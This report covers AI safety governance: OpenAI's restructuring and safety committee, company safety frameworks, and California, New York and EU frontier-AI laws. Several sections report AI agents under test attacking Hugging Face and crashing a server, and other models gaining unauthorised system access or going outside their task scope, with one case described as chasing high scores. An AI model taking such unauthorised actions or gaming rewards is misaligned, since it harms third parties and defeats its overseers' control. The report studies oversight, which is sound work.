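In April 2025 a group including former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Oliver Hart asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's restructuring plan. Their open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, argued that the plan was illegal and would remove essential safeguards. The campaign of the same name that grew out of the letter later pointed out that the plan gave the charity no explicit role in AI safety. A separate petition from non-profits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.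 OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

OpenAI had changed its plan before it sent that reply on 15 May. On 5 May it announced that the charity would keep control of the new company. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

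### Why two attorneys general could bargain

A charity has no owners who could sue if its directors misuse its assets, so the state can sue instead. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries under state law, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 after news of the planned conversion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority over OpenAI, even though it is a Delaware charity, because California law covers outside charities that do business or hold assets in the state.

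Either attorney general could have sued to block the restructuring. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings as saying, when the review ended, that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The investors' deadline made this threat more serious. A lawsuit with, say, a 20% chance of delaying the restructuring beyond 2025 would have meant an expected loss of $4 billion from the SoftBank round. Leaving safety decisions with the charity probably cost investors much less than that, and they still got shares without a profit cap.

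Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake that Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services (Fortune, 2025).

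The terms below come from the Delaware announcement and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Term | What is known since |
|---|---|
| The charity alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Two new directors joined both boards in July 2026 |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The rule is in the company's charter, but OpenAI had not published its scope by September 2026 |
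| The charity's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models; it can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | The chair testified to two formal requests for a delay |
| The committee's chair sits only on the charity's board but can attend the company's board meetings | Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, is still chair |
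| Within a year, a second director must sit only on the charity's board | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026 |
| The company must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission | It had published no report by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's leaders must meet California's officials regularly, and the charity must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission | Nothing about the meetings is public |

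The committee's authority dates from a decision by the charity's board in September 2024, so the attorneys general mostly protected an existing power from a restructuring that might have ended it. They also made the arrangement enforceable. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent, and either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. But the charity still seems free to weaken the committee's authority, because the agreement requires only advance notice of such changes.

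California also obtained OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state, which has more to do with local jobs than with existential risk.

### What the safety committee has done

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had held up other releases. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The committee existed before the settlement, so the delays may also predate it.

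The hacking incident of July 2026 was a harder test. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of the company's own tests, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the AI agents being tested crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not yet released the models. The committee's authority also covers development, but its part-time members could have used it in time only if someone had told them about the problem. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had, and found no evidence that the charity employed staff to help with oversight.

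Staff may also be less willing to bring problems to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the committee that their dismissal in October had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training language models at OpenAI before leaving in 2021, added to the committee's expertise. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the committee has the final say on releases, including that of the Astra model the week before he joined. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, outsiders can verify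 little of what the committee has done.

California's response to the hack went beyond the settlement. Bonta opened an investigation in September. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena by 2 October. On 16 November he sued, asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay penalties, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

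The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the charity as well as the company, and alleges that they tested models without proper oversight, knowing the models were dangerous. Its claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If he is right, the regular meetings he negotiated in 2025 did not give him the information he needed.

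### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, donated to it and now owns a competitor, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose by building a for-profit business. OpenAI replied that his donations had come without conditions and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its original promises (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

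The lawsuit won no change at OpenAI, but it forced the company's leaders to answer questions under oath. Kolter disclosed the committee's two requests for delay while testifying. The trial also revealed directors' business interests. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the settlement's first year, lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares.

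### Whether the charity kept control

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Kolter's later testimony that the committee had delayed products weakens Weissman's argument. But there were only two delays, and the reasons for them are not known, so they are weak evidence that the charity would stop a model on which the company's future depended.

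A confrontation between the charity's board and the company's is hard to imagine because nine of the charity's eleven directors sit on both. To replace the company's board, they would have to remove themselves. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, contradicted the settlement by calling the charity a "grantmaking organization" and describing the company as the part that "ensures safety".

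The restructuring had a more mixed effect on the charity's finances. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors put in $10 billion under the old cap of 100 times their money, so that they could receive at most $1 trillion. If OpenAI became worth $5 trillion, the charity would get the other $4 trillion under the cap, compared with $1.3 trillion from its 26% of the shares. If OpenAI were worth only $500 billion, the charity would get nothing under the cap but $130 billion from its shares. The restructuring therefore gave the charity money it can spend sooner, but cost it the most if AGI makes one company enormously rich, which is the future its founders worried about.

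The charity's new wealth also gives it a reason not to use its power. By September 2026 its shares in OpenAI were worth nearly $200 billion. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the charity would lose almost $20 billion that it could have given away. Its directors must ignore the company's profits when they decide on safety, but they would still know about the potential loss.

The charity kept legal control over safety but has yet to show that it can use this control against the company's wishes. The control is still valuable because a more determined board could use it, and the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises. But a board that tried would face the same problem as in 2023, because the staff work for the company and could again threaten to leave.

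### What the attorneys general changed

OpenAI abandoned its plan to release the business from the charity's control, and outsiders can confirm much of what replaced it, including the new directors. The cause is unusually clear because OpenAI credited the attorneys general at the time. The campaigners' influence is harder to judge, because Jennings began her review six months before the open letter, but OpenAI said that civic leaders had also influenced its decision.

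The settlement is only thirteen months old, and it could come under strain if OpenAI goes public. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to do so in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), although Altman has called the idea unwise. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the charity would keep its right to choose directors and that the committee would keep its powers. A coalition whose letter the Economic Security Project published in May also wants an independent valuation of the charity's assets before any sale.

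This concession bears more directly on catastrophic risk than most others, because the committee can stop one of the most capable developers from releasing a dangerous model. Some customers would move to rivals during a long delay, reducing the benefit. The same approach would not work on those rivals, because no charity controls Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX.

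## AI companies' own safety promises

If no charity controls an AI developer, its public promises are the main restraint on it apart from the law. AI companies made some of these promises to governments and wrote others into policies they are free to change.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards apply when a model reaches a given level of danger. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI.

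Under these rules, a company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and promises certain safeguards for any model that has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the safeguards for such models, including filters on questions and answers and protection against model theft.

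OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and the top rating is Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists two capabilities, either of which would give a model that rating in cybersecurity. One is finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. The other is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

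Companies set thresholds in advance so that managers do not have to improvise under the pressure of a launch. This works only if the tests can detect when a model has crossed a threshold, and if the company does not then change the threshold.

### Grading the promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders probe its models for dangerous behaviour. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

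The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company has good reason to keep its defences against theft secret, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. A high score also doesn't prove that the promise changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the design of the commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor them.

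*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the promises in 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger promises were clearly feasible.

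Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

Sam Coggins and colleagues sorted the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether they demanded, encouraged or allowed an action. They concluded in their paper's title that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". If they are right, outsiders could hardly ever show that OpenAI had broken it.

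### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, which had scored highest. The company had described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that language. The table lists the main changes that Williams and Freund describe.

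| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would stop if it could not keep risk acceptable | No promise to stop |
| Security against theft by states | A requirement for more dangerous models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic would explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable | A higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and no promise of such a case |
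| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | In force | Still in force, whatever rivals do |
| Reporting | Mostly on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals that do not bind the company |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the results came in. The US government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness. No company could meet some of the highest standards alone, and the think tank RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

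Anthropic's underlying argument was that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told *TIME*, in remarks repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

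On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of changes to the policy that its newest model had not reached the old threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. Critics can fairly say that it dropped the duty just as the duty was about to become burdensome. But the episode also supports Anthropic's argument that burdensome duties tempt a company to decide that its model falls just short of the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on that model's potential for sabotage, which covered part of what the old rule would have required.

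Williams and Freund give the critics' other arguments. They argue that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A published report will not alarm governments the way a pause would have, and companies that copied Anthropic's policy may now weaken theirs too. If competition is the obstacle, they argue, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation. It could also have added promises that were easy to keep, such as employing a minimum number of safety staff.

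They nevertheless became more favourable. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. Since 2024 the policy had also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, likewise stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise its commitments, though it was easy to get the impression that it had bound itself.

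The escape clause also weakens Anthropic's case for the change, because it already protected the company from falling behind a reckless rival, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to regulate. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and relax them if others fell short. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted that approach, each could wait for the others indefinitely.

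### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, after the July hacking incident. The main pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the incident. It suspended internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and added that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued.

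OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August. It also confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model to be rated Critical. Two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning about the model, OpenAI began to release it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got it first, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. Paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). The run that OpenAI held back longest was for later versions of Astra, so holding it back did not delay this release.

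OpenAI used the time to isolate its test systems and extend its monitoring. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are now expected to stop the activity that triggered it. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI has other filters that may catch the requests Astra does not refuse.

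### What caused the pause

The incident led OpenAI to halt some research work immediately, before it had concluded that Astra might be Critical. The written rule better explains why OpenAI then restricted Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

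Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier. Yet it too suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The two companies had different rules but similar accidents, and by early September they were the only leading developers to have announced such pauses. This suggests that the accidents influenced their decisions to pause more than the rules did.

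Staff may have helped bring about the pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an AI commentator who posts as Roon asked whether the pauses were a success for the July staff letter. But OpenAI had begun stopping work before the letter appeared, so at most the letter probably made a longer pause easier to defend inside the company.

No law is known to have forced the pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of it. However, California can now fine a developer that breaks its own published framework.

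The companies had commercial reasons both to pause and to keep the pause short. Nolan notes that both were reportedly preparing to go public at around a trillion dollars, and investors would not welcome models that attack other businesses. But a long delay would have sent customers to rivals. In the yielding model, the incident raised *p* by making the danger of carrying on much harder to dismiss, while limiting the pause to two weeks kept *C* small. The same calculation might not lead to a six-month pause.

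### A limit for all developers

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

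Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a sentence and gives the next three words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the reciprocal is the perplexity, 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

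Such a figure is easy to calculate, and companies could compare results if they all used the same text and units. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the figure leaves out much of what makes models capable and can easily be gamed. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

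That last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended this kind of training in the summer, and both have named flaws in it as a likely source of their models' misbehaviour. A limit on perplexity could therefore steer developers towards reinforcement learning despite these problems.

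Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, so he did not reject pacing. An agreement that covered every leading developer would also resolve Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. But nobody has agreed to a limit yet, and rivals that agree to hold back products may need government approval to avoid breaking competition law.

### Why outside audits matter

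Nearly everything the public knows about the two pauses comes from the companies that paused. They wrote the rules, ran the tests and decided when it was safe to resume. Even an honest company can make mistakes in this work. Anthropic admitted in August that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and so left the tasks in use too long.

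An audit lets outsiders verify that a company is keeping a promise. It raises *p* because a broken promise is more likely to be discovered. Audits would help most where test results are ambiguous, since a company that wants to launch has an incentive to read them favourably. A limit on capability would also need auditors, because otherwise each developer would have to trust its rivals' figures.

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents. Anthropic gave METR access to records from outside the incident period and allowed employees to share confidential information. Anthropic's first agreement with METR lasts eight weeks, and METR can extend it only if Anthropic agrees. OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research, which concluded that OpenAI's agents had been chasing high scores rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme, according to Nolan.

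Companies can also keep auditors out. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, which had tested earlier Anthropic models before release. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that similar American organisations did get access, and describes fears of protectionism. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, but an auditor who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid findings the company would dislike.

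Anthropic's framework now gives outsiders a somewhat stronger position. In February, the framework required an outside review of a risk report only if the model was extremely capable and the company had removed a lot from the published version. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and veto the company's choice of reviewers.

### Which promises have held

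The strongest evidence that a framework changed a developer's conduct comes from Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched them on in May 2025 to comply with its policy, and says the policy led its staff to build better filters. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, but it is plausible because the policy had specified these safeguards in detail. The safeguards have lasted and bear directly on catastrophic risk. Some other companies have adopted similar filters, which matters because an attacker needs only one capable model without them.

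Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months and is not known to have stopped any AI model. The difference between this promise and the filters fits the yielding model, since Anthropic found the burden of the filters acceptable but expected to lose its place at the frontier if it paused.

The summer's pauses changed what both companies did, mainly because of the incidents. It is too early to say how long the caution will last, but Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI withheld the model in late September because the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. The effect on catastrophic risk is harder to judge. Two leading rivals slowed down at about the same time, which limited substitution, but neither had any assurance that the other would. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards group,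 told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

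## Laws on frontier AI developers in California, New York and the European Union

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law required it to keep that promise. Legislators in California have been trying since 2024 to pass laws that bind frontier developers. The governor vetoed their first bill, which was strict. A second became law in 2025, after legislators had removed much of what the industry disliked.

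### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, keep a way to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers over serious harm.

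OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign it.

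Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Other critics said that the fixed computing threshold might in time cover routine work while missing smaller models that were just as capable, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary (2025).

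That is a fair objection to a fixed number, but probably not Newsom's main one, because the law he signed a year later uses the same number and applies its main duties to even fewer companies.

### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies choose and disclose their own precautions and the state checks what they disclose. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced that he had used the experts' advice to expand a smaller bill, SB 53 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

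California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. It must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

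*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists what the bill's supporters gave up "to address opposition concerns". They dropped compulsory audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases where someone is hurt.

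Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, still opposed SB 53 at that stage. Three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted further changes. Anthropic supported the bill. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) reports that some opponents of SB 1047 also came to support SB 53, including the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who praised it as more realistic. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

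Whistleblower protection shrank too. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it excludes contractors. Winshell (2025) considers it largely empty in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would probably not have qualified. An older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, but an engineer who reports something dangerous and legal has little protection.

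SB 53 also stops Californian cities from making their own rules on catastrophic AI risk. They therefore can't impose a moratorium on an AI company's work over such risks, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did with some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT in 1976.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

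The EU's AI Act covers far more than frontier developers. One part regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
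|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Anyone supplying such models in the EU, with more duties for systemic risk |
| What they owe | A published framework that they must follow; a report on each new model | Much the same | Technical documents and a copyright policy; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity |
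| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay, for systemic-risk models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the EU can also restrict a model's sale |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

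New York's law may prove stronger than the table suggests. The state's financial regulator can write further rules without a new statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a law of the same type.

The penalties differ greatly in how much they deter. The invented AI company that would lose $6 billion by delaying a model for six months would lose about $33 million a day. It would not delay the model by a day to avoid a $1 million fine, even if the fine were certain. If its annual turnover were $30 billion, the EU could fine it $900 million. To avoid that fine, it would accept up to 27 days of delay if the fine were certain, but less than three days if the chance of a fine were one in ten.

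Losing access to the European market would cost the company more. If it earned a fifth of its turnover there, exclusion would cost it $6 billion a year. The threat of exclusion gives the EU leverage, provided that companies believe European governments would accept losing the product.

### The hack nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the sort of accident Wiener had warned about. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, concluded that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured. SB 53 covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, but not during tests designed to draw out such behaviour. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover similar break-ins by models at Anthropic and Meta either.

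Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He was running for Congress when he said so, but he has a good case, because the bill would have required developers to report incidents in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. It would also have required audits. Outside researchers did investigate the hack, but under OpenAI's terms they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

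The failure matters because SB 53 is mainly meant to inform the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning: legislators should first make companies produce evidence, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. A reporting rule that misses the year's best-known AI accident produces very little evidence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

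In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation that a developer had breached California's AI safety law. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

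No developer is known to have been fined under SB 53. When the attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November, he relied on older, more general laws.

The EU learned of the hack from OpenAI's blog. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained about this and urged the EU's AI Office to be more assertive, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the office's new powers. The office gained those powers on 2 August, a few weeks after the hack, and can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. But its evaluation unit has few people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

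On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets them as the end of a cooperative phase. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for AI in high-risk uses until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

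### How companies responded

Companies can show that they meet the EU's rules on general-purpose models by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the law, so it has to satisfy the AI Office by other means, which may mean answering more questions. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which suggests that companies' objections to the code were not limited to its provisions on catastrophic risk.

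Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to make years of voluntary promises enforceable by the state. The leading developers had already published frameworks, so the law mostly changed what happens if they break them. Companies can still weaken their frameworks. Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law required only that it publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

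The law may discourage strong promises. Suppose one company promises to stop training at a certain level of danger and another promises only to consider stopping. If both continue past that level, California can fine only the first. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Competition alone is enough to explain this, and Anthropic cited it as its reason, but the risk of a fine would now give a company's lawyers another reason to avoid firm promises.

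### Whether the companies wrote the rules

One accusation against leading AI companies is that they ask for heavy rules because small competitors can't afford to comply. The evidence for this is weak in California. The largest companies fought the stricter bill, SB 1047, and SB 53 exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its duties.

The other version, in which companies accept a law once it requires little more than they already do, fits the record much better. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of SB 53's stronger provisions to industry lobbying, and the committee's list supports that account. Tran makes a similar complaint about the EU, where companies, member states and American trade negotiators pressed for weaker rules.

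People also move between the two sides. *Trust but Verify* is meant to guide how California applies its law. Of the people who wrote or advised on it, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives incident reports. Few people understand the subject, and all three employers want to hire those who do, so these moves don't necessarily mean the advice was biased.

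Wiener replies that he needed a bill Newsom would sign. After the veto, the realistic alternative to a weak law was probably no law. A weak law can also be strengthened later. Since the hack, OpenAI's leaders have called for California to strengthen SB 53, and legislators soon tested whether the company meant it.

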